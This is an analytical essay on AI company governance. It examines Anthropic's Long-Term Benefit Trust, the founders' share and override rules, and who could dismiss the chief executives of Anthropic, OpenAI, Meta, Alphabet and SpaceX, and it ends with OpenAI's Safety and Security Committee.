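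Shah, the Trust's chair, has described its role broadly enough to allow such choices. He said that it was to appoint directors who would ensure that Anthropic "responsibly balances its commitment to stockholders and its public benefit mission", and he praised Narasimhan for a career spent looking after new science responsibly. Daniela Amodei noted that Narasimhan had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in one of the most heavily regulated industries. Drug companies have to prove that a powerful product is safe before they sell it, which AI companies mostly do not, so his experience is more relevant than one would guess from his job title.

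Anthropic takes a similarly broad view of what trustees need to know. When Cuéllar joined, Shah said the Trust needed leaders who understood AI's effects on competition and the balance of power between countries. Daniela Amodei expected Bernanke to help the company anticipate what AI would do to workers and economies. Stubbs, who has written about how models can give researchers different answers to the same question, is the closest of the four to technical work on AI.

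The events at OpenAI in 2023 lend some support to the Trust's preference for experienced executives. A director who has replaced the head of a large organisation before would be more likely to line up a successor and prepare an explanation than OpenAI's directors were. Business experience can also help a director recognise when a chief executive is hiding bad news.

But directors also need to understand the information they receive. In 2023 Anthropic said the Trust was meant, for example, to ensure that the company's leaders carefully evaluate future models for catastrophic risks and that those models are secure enough to withstand a hostile state. It expected the Trust to deal mainly with such long-range questions and to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy. Both examples call for technical judgement. A director without it can hire experts or question the safety staff, but will find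 it hard to tell whether to trust a reassuring test result. Aghion and Tirole's model implies that a board tends to accept the chief executive's judgement when it cannot assess a proposal itself.

This gap also affects the board's safety and risk committee, whose members were Narasimhan and Liddell when Anthropic filed its prospectus (KSL). The Trust elected both, so the founders did not elect the people who examine the company's most dangerous work. Neither is an AI researcher, though, and the committee probably relies heavily on Anthropic's staff to explain what the models can do.

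The complaint is therefore fair about the four directors as a group, though less so about any one appointment. They do not all need to be AI safety researchers, and a board made up only of such researchers might handle investors, audits and a change of leadership poorly. But one safety researcher among the four would have given the others someone to consult when managers and safety staff disagreed. In October 2026 the Trust had room to add one, since one director's seat and one trustee's place were vacant.

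## How founders and stockholders can override a trust

Anthropic's stockholders have been able to change or end the Trust since it began in 2023. They need a large majority but not the trustees' consent. The rules for Anthropic's listing in November 2026 kept an override but gave the company's seven founders the main role in it and employees a smaller one. At OpenAI, only the Foundation's own board can give up the stock that provides the Foundation's power over directors.

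### The supermajority of 2023

Delaware's default rules would make the Trust hard to override, because a class of shares generally gets its own vote on changes that harm its rights, and the Trust holds all the Class T stock. Anthropic therefore added an exception, which it calls a "failsafe". Fried and Reiter (2026), two legal scholars at Harvard, call it a "kill switch" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Anthropic explained in 2023 that the majority required to use the exception would rise as the Trust gained seats, because the company would by then have more experience with the arrangement and more would be at stake. It did not give the percentages.

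In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of Anthropic's secrecy about the Trust, obtained the company's certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware and published what he found. The certificate required any amendment modifying the Trust to be approved by a supermajority of stockholders, called the "Transfer Approval Threshold", and by at least 75% of the board.

The requirement for board approval gave the Trust little protection at first. In May 2024 the Trust had elected only one of Anthropic's four directors, so the other three made up exactly the 75% of the board needed to approve an amendment. On the planned board of five, with three directors elected by the Trust, an amendment would have needed four votes, including at least two from the Trust's directors. Those directors are not trustees and might decide that the company would be better off without the Trust, but the trustees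 could replace a director they expected to vote that way.

The supermajority also depended on whose shares counted. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME in 2024 that Amazon and Google held no voting shares and so would not count towards it. Neither would investors from the Series B funding round, much of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought. These exclusions kept Amazon and Google from voting to end the Trust and gave the founders a larger share of the vote.

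Anthropic could change the balance of votes by issuing or transferring stock. The certificate required it to give the Trust five days to intervene first, but only if the stock carried at least half of the total vote. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2%, though he was unsure how much trouble that would cause the company. Under the 50% threshold, Anthropic could apparently have placed 49% of the vote with a friendly investor without warning the trustees.

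He also found an apparent contradiction. One article seemed to prevent Anthropic from taking power away from the holder of the Class T stock while the stock existed, but another set out how to amend the Trust's powers. He suspected he had misread the first article. He thought the stockholders' power over the Trust probably came mostly from the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

### A share that always has 50.1%

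The founders' Class F share keeps 50.1% of the general vote however many other shares Anthropic issues, because, according to Libnanews, the company recalculates the share's weight for each vote. If the Class A shares sold to the public have 1 billion votes, the Class F share has about 1.004 billion. If Anthropic issues another 500 million Class A shares, the Class F share rises to about 1.506 billion. The founders' financial stake can therefore shrink without affecting their majority.

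Founder LLC holds the share. Its seven members are the two Amodeis, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

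Each member has one vote, and a majority normally decides how to use the share, so any four of the seven can direct it, but Dario Amodei cannot do so alone. If no position wins a majority, the Class F vote generally divides in proportion to the Class A holders' votes, provided that enough of them take part. On a yes-or-no question, the seven members can fail to reach a majority only if somebody abstains or has left.

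The founders also own Class A shares, which they can vote as they like. After the listing, each held about 3.2% of that class, or 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express. Together, their own shares gave them 11.2% of the total vote, and all other Class A holders had 38.7%.

Suppose investors propose a candidate for one of the three board seats the Trust does not fill. Every Class A holder outside Founder LLC supports her, as do three of the seven founders. The other four founders prefer the company's candidate.

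| Share of the total vote | Company's candidate | Investors' candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Class F share | 50.1% | 0% |
| Founders' own Class A shares | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| All other Class A shares | 0% | 38.7% |
| Total | 56.5% | 43.5% |

The four founders win, although they personally own less than 13% of the Class A shares and all the other Class A holders voted against them. If one of the four abstains, the founders are split three to three, and the Class F votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes cast, which lets ordinary investors decide the outcome. About 90% of the Class A votes cast are for the investors' candidate, so she also gets about 90% of the Class F vote and wins.

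Anthropic justifies this arrangement by saying that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". In the filing, the company also warns investors that the structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. On that view, the Class F share and the Trust are both meant to keep investors from pushing the company away from its mission, but the Trust is also supposed to oversee the founders.

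The Class F share carries no vote in electing the Trust's directors, but it might matter if one of them were accused of serious misconduct. Delaware's default rule protects those directors only from removal without cause, so four founders could perhaps remove one for fraud or neglect of duty, unless Anthropic's certificate rules this out. The Trust could then elect a replacement.

### Employees' votes and the end of the Trust

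Employees who are not co-founders can hold Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes on a limited set of matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi explains that these votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares employees have pledged to charity. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, but the Class E votes are probably concentrated among early employees, who had the most shares to pledge.

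Giving votes to people who have pledged their shares to charity makes some sense, because they will not personally profit when those shares rise. They may still want the price to rise so that their chosen charities get more money. They also have salaries, colleagues and perhaps other shares to protect. The founders are in a similar position, as they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times.

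An ordinary vote of the Class F share is not enough to end the Trust, because the Class T arrangement has its own conditions for amendment. Accounts of the prospectus differ on those conditions. According to thezvi, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Other press accounts mention a vote of all seven founders together with a majority of stockholders, or a vote of 85% of the Class A shares once the founders' share is gone.

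These accounts are compatible if they describe different periods. The Class E shares end when the Class F share does, so the founders and employees can combine their votes only while the founders' share exists. The 85% rule would apply afterwards. Libnanews also reports that Founder LLC needs more than a simple majority for some decisions, which would fit a requirement that all seven founders agree to end the Trust.

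The order of the two periods is fairly certain because it follows from the terms of the shares, but the exact majorities are much less so. The effect of "a majority of stockholders" in the first period could also vary widely depending on which shares the phrase covers.

If it includes the Class F share, the founders already have a majority with their 50.1%. If it covers only Class A shares, they start with about 22.4% and need another 27.6%, which is roughly 36% of the Class A shares held by others. If Class E votes also count, they could supply some or all of the difference. This last reading fits thezvi's description best, because on the first reading the founders would not need the employees.

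The directors might also have to agree, since a change to a Delaware company's certificate normally needs the board's approval. The Trust's directors are supposed to be a majority of the board, but while one of their seats is vacant, Dario Amodei's tie-breaking vote might let the other directors approve the change without them. The vacancy could therefore affect the Trust's survival as well as its influence over ordinary business, unless the certificate still requires a larger majority of the board for such a change.

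Ending the Trust would probably give its four board seats to the general stockholder vote. Four founders could then choose all seven directors for as long as the Class F share existed. The founders may not want this, but they would gain the most from removing the Trust and would have the largest say in whether that happens.

According to KSL, the filing provides for the loss of the Class T stock to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the stock passed to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission, the directors' legal duties would not change, and they would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit. However, Anthropic created the Trust because it thought such duties were not enough.

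The Class E shares also give Anthropic's employees a formal vote, which OpenAI's employees lacked when they threatened to leave in 2023. If Anthropic's trustees replaced directors to dismiss Dario Amodei, employees could make the same threat, and those with Class E shares could also vote with the founders to overrule the Trust. Overruling it would be useful if the trustees had made a serious mistake, but harmful if they were right and employees had heard only the founders' account.

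### When the founders' share lapses

The Class F share lapses after most of the founders have left. If Founder LLC has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition period begins. After these two periods, which total about a year and a half, Anthropic takes back the Class F and Class E shares and pays nothing for them. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the founders' special vote.

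Control of the Class F share can become much more concentrated before then. It takes four of the seven founders to form a majority, but the share can continue with only three founders, and then two are enough. Those two could direct 50.1% of the general vote for as long as the third stayed. If the share keeps its vote during the transition period, the two who remain after the third leaves could control it for another year and a half, as long as they agree.

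Once the share is gone, the Class A holders elect the three ordinary directors, and the Trust continues to elect the rest. The trustees would then have much more independence, especially if ending the Trust takes 85% of the Class A shares. Anyone with just over 15% could then keep the Trust in place, and five founders who had left the company but kept their current holdings would together have about 16%. If the rule counts all Class A shares, including those whose holders do not vote, ordinary investors might fail to reach 85% even with little opposition.

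According to thezvi, the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and the Trust will run it only after enough of them have left. He expects the founders' share to lapse well after the date by which Anthropic anticipates AI transforming the world. If he is right, the Trust will be most secure only after the decisions for which Anthropic created it. But several founders could leave sooner, over a disagreement or for personal reasons, and the three-founder rule would then make the change happen earlier.

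### The case that the Trust is powerless

Stein-Perlman first set out his argument in 2024, when the Trust had just elected its first director. Stockholders could change or abolish the Trust without the trustees' consent, and he argued that because the trustees know this, the threat could keep them from opposing stockholders even if nobody ever carried it out. He also thought Anthropic could publish the rules with little downside and would probably have done so if they made the Trust look strong. He concluded that the public evidence was compatible with the Trust losing its powers as soon as it did something stockholders disliked.

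His argument is strongest on the threat of an override. Trustees who wanted to remove a director would have to consider whether the founders would accept it, and they might choose a milder course without telling anyone why. Outsiders would then see no conflict between the Trust and the company, which they would also expect if the company were behaving well.

The Trust might still delay a reckless decision or make one harder to carry out, even if the founders could eventually have the Trust abolished. A supermajority is difficult to assemble, and voting to abolish a safety body would embarrass a company that presents safety as its purpose. Someone would have to propose the vote and explain it to employees and customers, and the trustees could publish their objections in the meantime.

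Stein-Perlman accepted part of this after reading the certificate. He thought the board's 75% requirement would give the Trust considerable protection against amendments once it had elected three of five directors. He also found no obviously bad clause, which he considered mildly good news. His main concerns remained because he could not see the trust agreement and did not know who held the voting shares. He allowed that another group might need to intervene if the Trust collapsed or did something illegitimate, and he did not claim that the Trust should have as much power as possible.

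One reader went further and argued that Amazon and Google would not have invested billions of dollars in a company whose trustees could halt its work for months or years. Others replied that investors often accept a risk of losing everything if the possible gains are large enough, and that the two companies may have thought a halt unlikely. The investments are therefore weak evidence about the Trust's legal power, and may be better evidence of how investors expected the trustees to behave.

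The law professor Roberto Tallarita, whom Fried and Reiter cite, argued more broadly in 2023 that even creative governance structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive" at OpenAI, because the company needed so much outside money. Fried and Reiter also describe pressure from founders and from employees paid in shares. At Anthropic, these two groups can formally act together. The founders know the company best, and the employees do work that nobody else could quickly take over. If both groups opposed the trustees, they could probably win an informal contest as well as a vote, so the trustees would need the support of at least one group.

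### The case against guardians whom nobody can remove

Fried and Reiter think that overseers may do too much as well as too little. They study "self-appointed mission guardians", people who can override investors for the sake of a company's mission and who answer only to themselves. Others can measure and reward how well directors pursue profit, but a goal such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for a company to pay guardians according to how well they pursue it. If investors cannot replace guardians either, one with poor judgement may harm both the investors and the mission. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble".

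The main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, which the consumer goods group Unilever bought in 2000. In the sale, Unilever agreed to a Ben & Jerry's board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever kept control of operations and finances. The two sides settled disagreements in private for about twenty years.

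In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the company would not renew the licence of the business that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, and the dispute led to counter-boycotts and lawsuits. During the dispute Unilever's chief executive resigned, and the group lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli business what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, so the directors had helped bring about the outcome they set out to prevent. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream businesses into a separate company.

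Fried and Reiter put OpenAI in the same category. They write that its directors endangered investors by dismissing Altman, and that the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety later left, some to start potential competitors. They know of only two companies whose investors had no way to dismiss such guardians, and both had a very public breakdown. They suggest that Anthropic may have avoided one because its stockholders can remove the Trust's powers. They think such an override reduces the risk to investors but makes the guardians more likely to do too little.

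Two cases are little evidence, and neither fits the argument perfectly. Ben & Jerry's directors could start a dispute with Unilever but not win it, because Unilever controlled the business and could hand the rights to the Israeli company. This could suggest that guardians need more power, or at least that companies should state which group prevails when they split a decision between two. OpenAI's directors also could not make their decision last. WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety had not motivated them, so it is unclear whether they were sacrificing investors' interests to their view of the mission.

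Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. He and Reiter do not claim to know whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI whom investors cannot remove, and they acknowledge that AI, unlike ice cream, could threaten humanity. A loss that looks excessive to an investor may be reasonable if it helps avoid a catastrophe. But they add that guardians at one or two companies may achieve little if competitors pursue whatever those companies give up.

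Their warning about judgement applies to the Trust even if one rejects the two examples. Its trustees could dismiss good directors because they misread a safety test, or dismiss them just when the company needed stable leadership. Stein-Perlman agrees with Fried and Reiter that someone may have to restrain the trustees. They differ mainly over how easily stockholders should be able to do so.

Who can use the override matters as much as the majority it requires. In May 2026, before Anthropic made its prospectus public, Fried and Reiter described an override that a supermajority of investors could use. If the founders' agreement is now necessary, outside investors cannot use the override on their own while the Class F share exists. An investor who thinks the trustees are destroying the company would have to persuade the founders. The founders could also use the override against trustees who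 were restraining them for good reason.

An override could be harder to misuse if it required the consent of people who don't work for Anthropic and wouldn't gain control if the Trust were removed. For example, the founders might have to wait several months, during which the trustees could publish their case, and then win a separate majority of the Class A shares not held by founders or employees. Outside investors could then stop the founders from abolishing the Trust for their own convenience, though some would surely vote for whichever side promised higher profits.

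## Who could dismiss the chief executive today

Neither Anthropic's Trust nor the OpenAI Foundation appears to have direct power to dismiss a chief executive. At both companies the board decides by vote, as it normally would at Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX, which develop AI without an oversight body. The companies differ in how many directors would have to agree and who could replace those directors afterwards.

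In the table, "stated" means a company's documents or filings contain the rule, and "default law" means the rule applies unless those documents change it. "Unclear" means public accounts do not settle the matter.

| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | What could block or undo it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board, with four votes if all seven directors attend | A dissent or vacancy among the Trust's four seats; founders and employees overruling the Trust | Stated: who elects the directors. Default law: the board's power to dismiss. Unclear: how many trustees must agree, and whether a dismissal needs a larger majority |
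| OpenAI | The board of OpenAI Group, with five votes if all nine directors attend | Directors' reluctance; pressure from staff and investors | Stated: the Foundation's power over directors. Default law: the board's power to dismiss. Unclear: what the private bylaws add |
| Meta | The board, by majority | Mark Zuckerberg can vote the directors out | Reported: his share of the votes. Default law: the rest |
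| Alphabet | The board, by majority | The founders' votes | Default law |
| SpaceX | The board, unless the company's documents provide otherwise | Elon Musk's voting power and any special terms | Default law. Unclear: the special terms |

### Anthropic's answer in 2023

Two weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, an Anthropic spokesperson told a journalist that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President (or any other employee of Anthropic)", according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)*. The spokesperson said this would still be true once the Trust had appointed three of the five directors.

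The spokesperson's statement was accurate, but it covered only the Trust. The trustees employ no one and cannot dismiss anyone. The directors can dismiss the chief executive under Delaware's default rule, and the spokesperson did not deny that a board with a Trust-elected majority could do so. The statement therefore does not show that Dario Amodei's job was safe from the Trust, though a customer who read it quickly might well have concluded otherwise.

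Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine events like those at OpenAI happening at Anthropic. At about the same time, the company's general counsel was telling investors and clients the opposite. His view was better supported in 2023, when the Trust was entitled to only one of five board seats. The documents now support Hadfield's view better, because the Trust has been entitled to four of seven seats since April 2026.

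NDTV Profit found that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing did not add a direct power to dismiss the chief executive. The filing also explicitly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Amodei's position therefore depends on the votes of the seven directors.

### Counting the votes at Anthropic

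The three directors who do not hold the Trust's seats are Amodei; his sister Daniela, who chairs the board; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors originally elected. Suppose all three oppose a dismissal and the ordinary rule applies, under which a motion needs a majority of the directors present.

| Situation | For dismissal | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four Trust-elected directors agree | 4 | 3 | Amodei loses the job |
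| One of the four votes against | 3 | 4 | He stays |
| One of the four attends but abstains | 3 | 3 | He stays |
| The fourth Trust seat is vacant | 3 | 3 | He stays |
| The Trust replaces the dissenter with someone who agrees | 4 | 3 | He loses the job |
| One of the four votes against, but both Amodeis stay out of the meeting | 3 | 2 | He loses the job |

The Trust's four directors outnumber the other three by one, so if those three oppose a dismissal, any one of the Trust's directors can block it. The five-seat board that Anthropic planned in 2023 would have had the same weakness, because the Trust would have needed the votes of all three of its directors.

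When all four agree, the other directors cannot stop them by staying away, because four directors make a quorum on a board of seven. With one Trust seat vacant, as it was in early October 2026, the remaining three cannot hold a valid meeting on their own, so the Amodeis and Razavi could prevent a vote by not attending. If they attended, the motion would fail on a tie, so the tie-breaking vote that loops attributes to the chief executive would make no difference. The tie-breaking vote could matter for motions Amodei wanted to pass, such as hiring a law firm to advise the board on the dispute.

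Razavi would be the most likely to cast a fourth vote during a vacancy. She has no family tie to Amodei, and investors might have their own reasons for wanting a new chief executive. Since the listing, however, the founders have decided who holds her seat through their Class F share (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), so they could replace her if they disliked her vote.

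Delaware's default rules do not automatically bar directors from voting on their own dismissal as chief executive, or on a brother's. If Anthropic has a conflict-of-interest rule that would keep both Amodeis out of the meeting, three of the remaining five directors could decide the vote. Whether Anthropic has such a rule could settle the outcome when the Trust's directors disagree.

A requirement for a larger majority would make it harder to dismiss the chief executive. In June, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported that certain decisions at Anthropic needed a supermajority of the board, but did not list them. This may be the old 61% rule, which was no longer in the certificate by October. If a similar rule survives in a private agreement and covers dismissing the chief executive, four votes out of seven would not be enough. The Trust's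 directors would need a fifth vote from Razavi or one of the Amodeis.

The four directors would also have to act fairly openly, at a meeting that the chief executive and his sister could attend. They could not use the written procedure open to OpenAI's directors in 2023, because they have no power to remove the Amodeis from the board first, and a unanimous written decision would need the chief executive's signature.

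A special meeting requires fair notice to every director, which would give Dario Amodei time to persuade one of the four. Anthropic's bylaws determine who can call one, and it could matter whether Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, can do so without Daniela Amodei. The four might prefer to raise the dismissal at a regular meeting, where they might not have to announce it in advance. Nasdaq also requires independent directors to meet regularly without executives. The Trust's directors could discuss a dismissal at those meetings before proposing it, though they could not decide it there.

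Unlike the trustees, these directors may hold a financial stake in Anthropic. Hastings has 9,410 restricted stock units, according to Financial Express. A charitable fund he set up also expressed a non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the listing, and Chris Liddell, another Trust-elected director, was linked to a proposed purchase of $3 million. These sums may matter little to people this wealthy, and Hastings would not personally profit from the charitable fund. But a dismissal would probably lower the share price temporarily, and the Trust needs all of its directors to accept that fall.

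### Replacing a director first

If one of the Trust's four directors refuses to support dismissing Amodei, the Trust can replace that director, and the new board can vote again. At least three of the four trustees in office in late October would have to agree to the replacement under any of the likely voting rules.

The trustees would need a successor ready before removing the dissenter. Otherwise, the vote would only change from a three-to-four defeat to a tie, which Amodei would survive. While the seat was empty, he could also use the tie-breaking vote. For example, if the certificate lets the board change the bylaws, he and his two allies might try to raise the majority needed to dismiss a chief executive. The Trust's directors could prevent this by refusing to attend, since three directors are not a quorum.

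The successor could not simply promise a vote in exchange for the seat, and might want several weeks to read the safety reports and question the staff. Amodei would know why the trustees had changed the board, so he could use those weeks to gather support among the other founders and the employees. Together, these groups may be able to overrule the Trust.

The outcome would also depend on which director dissented. If the dissenter held the seat that thezvi calls "trickier" and the founders had to approve candidates for it, the founders could reject each replacement and leave the board tied. The Trust could not break the tie by replacing its other three directors, because they already support the dismissal.

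The possibility of removal might still affect how the dissenter votes. A director who expects to lose the seat may resign or give way before the trustees act, which would give the trustees their result without a public dispute. But the Trust could lose the independent judgement it chose that director for. If the dissenter was the only person who had read the evidence carefully, replacing them would remove a good reason to wait.

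### What Amodei would keep

A dismissed chief executive keeps his board seat by default, and the Trust could not use its Class T share to remove Amodei from his, which is one of the three filled by the general stockholder vote. The founders have 50.1% of that vote, so four of them could keep him on the board even if every other stockholder wanted him removed. The company warns in its prospectus that its structure could make it harder for stockholders to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

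Amodei could therefore help choose his successor and question that person at every board meeting. The Trust's directors would need to stay united to keep outvoting him. The new chief executive might have no board seat unless the founders gave up one of theirs or the Trust gave up one of its four. Many employment contracts require dismissed chief executives to resign as directors, but it is unclear whether Amodei has agreed to this.

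Anthropic's first draft of the listing filing had no founder share, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), and an amendment late in the preparations added it. This Class F share lets the co-founders decide whether a dismissed chief executive stays on the board. Without it, ordinary investors might have been able to vote him off.

It is unclear from public accounts of the filing whether Amodei would keep his vote over the Class F share if he were dismissed. Only members the prospectus calls "Continuing Founders" have a vote, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026). The word "continuing" suggests that founders can lose this status, probably by leaving the company. But a dismissed chief executive who remained a director would not have left entirely, and the definition might treat him differently from someone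 who had resigned.

If Amodei kept his vote, he would still need three other founders to form a majority of the seven. If he lost it and nobody replaced him, four of the remaining six would have to agree. Dina also reports that the seven founders can name confidential, ranked successors, so the trustees could not be sure that the group would shrink. If a successor inherits a founder's vote, Amodei's could pass to someone the trustees had never heard of.

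### The route through the OpenAI Foundation

Neither the California agreement nor OpenAI's description of its structure gives the OpenAI Foundation direct power over the chief executive, Sam Altman. The Foundation can replace OpenAI Group's directors, and by default the law lets those directors dismiss him.

OpenAI Group's bylaws are private and may contain further rules about its officers. But under the Gorman ruling, a power for the Foundation to dismiss Altman directly would probably need a firmer basis than the bylaws, such as the certificate of incorporation. The Foundation's established route is therefore to replace directors of OpenAI Group and let the new board vote on whether to dismiss him.

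OpenAI Group had nine directors in September 2026, so five of them could dismiss Altman without the Foundation if everyone attended. All nine also sit on the Foundation's board, along with Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who have no vote at OpenAI Group. The table shows what happens if fewer than five of the nine want Altman to leave, assuming that Kolter and Christiano both support a dismissal and that a simple majority decides at the Foundation.

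| OpenAI Group directors for dismissal | Votes on the Foundation's board | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 7 of 11 | OpenAI Group's board can dismiss Altman at once |
| 4 of 9 | 6 of 11 | The Foundation can replace an opponent, and the new board can then dismiss him |
| 3 of 9 | 5 of 11 | Altman stays |

The two outside directors are decisive in only one of these cases, when they have four allies on OpenAI Group's board. Those four could lose a vote there and then win at the Foundation with the two outside directors' support. The overlap between the boards would help them do this quickly.

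The Foundation could even replace Altman himself on OpenAI Group's board. It can remove him without giving a reason, which Anthropic's Trust cannot do to Amodei. Altman would remain chief executive until the new board voted to dismiss him, and he would keep his seat on the Foundation's board unless that board removed him too. But support from his co-founders or investors could not keep him on OpenAI Group's board.

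Other stockholders have no formal way to stop a dismissal. They could later remove a few directors, but the Foundation would fill the empty seats. Even after the restructuring, the staff and investors who reversed Altman's 2023 dismissal could again make the company very hard to run without him.

Jesse Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023, though he thought they were "probably not going to do anything crazy". He wants people to judge the arrangement over decades, because later directors may get on less well with management. He is largely right about the directors' formal power, since the Foundation can replace every director and investors cannot overrule it.

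Gioino's description of the current board as selected by Altman himself is too strong. Adam D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, and Bret Taylor joined through a deal that the old directors helped negotiate. But most of the nine directors joined after Altman's return, and he has served with them long enough that they would probably need a serious new reason to vote against him.

Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the October 2025 agreement, should its structure make a stock market listing difficult. Letting investors elect some of the directors would change the counts above. For example, if investors elected four of nine directors and all four supported Altman, the Foundation would need all five of its appointees to agree to dismiss him, much as Anthropic's Trust needs all four of its directors.

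### Companies without an oversight body

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 14% of Meta but casts about 61% of the votes, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO: Oversubscription proves appetite, not understanding*. Meta's directors could still dismiss him under default law, because the board chooses the chief executive and his shares give him no extra votes at board meetings. A bare majority of the directors would be enough unless Meta's documents provide otherwise.

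The dismissal would probably not last. Zuckerberg could replace the directors who voted against him, and the new board could reappoint him. He would need both steps because the Gorman ruling would prevent him from reinstating himself by a stockholder vote alone. The other stockholders, who together have about 39% of the votes, could not block either step. The directors therefore have little reason to dismiss him unless they expect him to accept their decision.

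The same votes protect Zuckerberg from stockholders who object to his policies. All ten shareholder proposals at Meta failed in May 2026. According to The Straits Times, the company agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise such issues at annual meetings. A chief executive investors could dismiss might have made the same choices, since the policies were profitable. But shareholders who thought the risk too high could do little except sell their shares.

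A recapitalisation that would preserve Zuckerberg's control of Meta was challenged in the Delaware Court of Chancery the day after Anthropic published its prospectus, Legal 500 reports. The case could affect how long he keeps a majority of the votes, but it does not give the board or anyone else a new way to dismiss him.

Investors often accept such arrangements. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Ritter also found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4. The figures do not show that entrenched leaders cause better returns, because good companies may be able to demand more control for their founders.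 They also measure gains to investors, while an oversight body has to consider losses to everyone else.

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a slim majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, but they handed the post of chief executive to Sundar Pichai in 2019. By default, Alphabet's board can dismiss its chief executive by majority vote. The dismissal would probably last if both founders supported it, but if they did not, they could elect new directors to reverse it.

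Google DeepMind is Alphabet's main AI laboratory, and Alphabet's managers could normally dismiss its head without a stockholder vote. No separate trust or nonprofit chooses the people who supervise those managers. This makes the chain of command clearer than at Anthropic or OpenAI, but it leaves nobody outside the company with a formal say.

Elon Musk runs SpaceX, which now owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Whoever manages xAI therefore answers to SpaceX, and Musk's position depends on SpaceX's board and stockholders. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and Texas law lets a board remove officers, with or without cause, unless the company's governing documents provide otherwise.

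That exception could determine whether SpaceX's board can dismiss Musk. A certificate could, for example, require the consent of a special class of shares for a dismissal, and Musk might hold most of that class. The Straits Times reports that SpaceX's stock market listing concentrated power with him, whereas Anthropic divides votes among seven founders, but it does not give his share of the votes or the terms for removing him. If he has a majority of the votes and no further protection, his position is much the same as Zuckerberg's. If the documents also require his consent to a dismissal, SpaceX's directors could not remove him as chief executive even temporarily.

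## Powers short of dismissal: approvals, information and staff

Dismissing a chief executive requires a board majority and, in practice, employees who accept the result. An oversight body can also restrain a company by refusing consent to a model release, demanding more safety testing or insisting on seeing the results before anyone acts. At OpenAI, a committee of the Foundation's board holds powers of this kind. Anthropic's Trust has the right to advance notice of some decisions and, in one situation, the right to refuse.

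### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, not OpenAI Group, so its members owe their duty to the mission alone in that role. The restructuring agreements give the committee oversight of the company's safety and security practices in developing and releasing models. As Not For Private Gain explains, they also give it a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and the power to require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release.

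If OpenAI Group needs the committee's consent for a release, it has to wait until the committee agrees. Without that requirement, the release goes ahead unless the committee's members notice a problem and order a halt. The contract presumably specifies which decisions need consent, but OpenAI has not published it.

OpenAI has not explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision either. Releasing a model that can break into computer networks surely does. A launch date that leaves only a week for testing is less clear, because managers could call it a commercial matter and never bring it to the committee. Not For Private Gain asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which could be classified either way. The same phrase determines when OpenAI Group's directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests, so a narrow reading would weaken both that duty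 and the committee's oversight.

The Foundation's board set out the committee's authority in a resolution that all its directors approved in writing. That resolution is unpublished too. The directors, most of whom also sit on OpenAI Group's board, could probably narrow that authority by a later vote if the restructuring agreements allowed it, and outsiders might not find out.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the published policy that guides its decisions on whether a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025, before the restructuring. It has an internal Safety Advisory Group judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework does not reflect the committee's move to the nonprofit or the committee's power to stop a deployment. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would update the framework.

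The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is the May 2026 testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, in *Musk v. Altman*. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, and this had also delayed a model. He said there had been no pushback.

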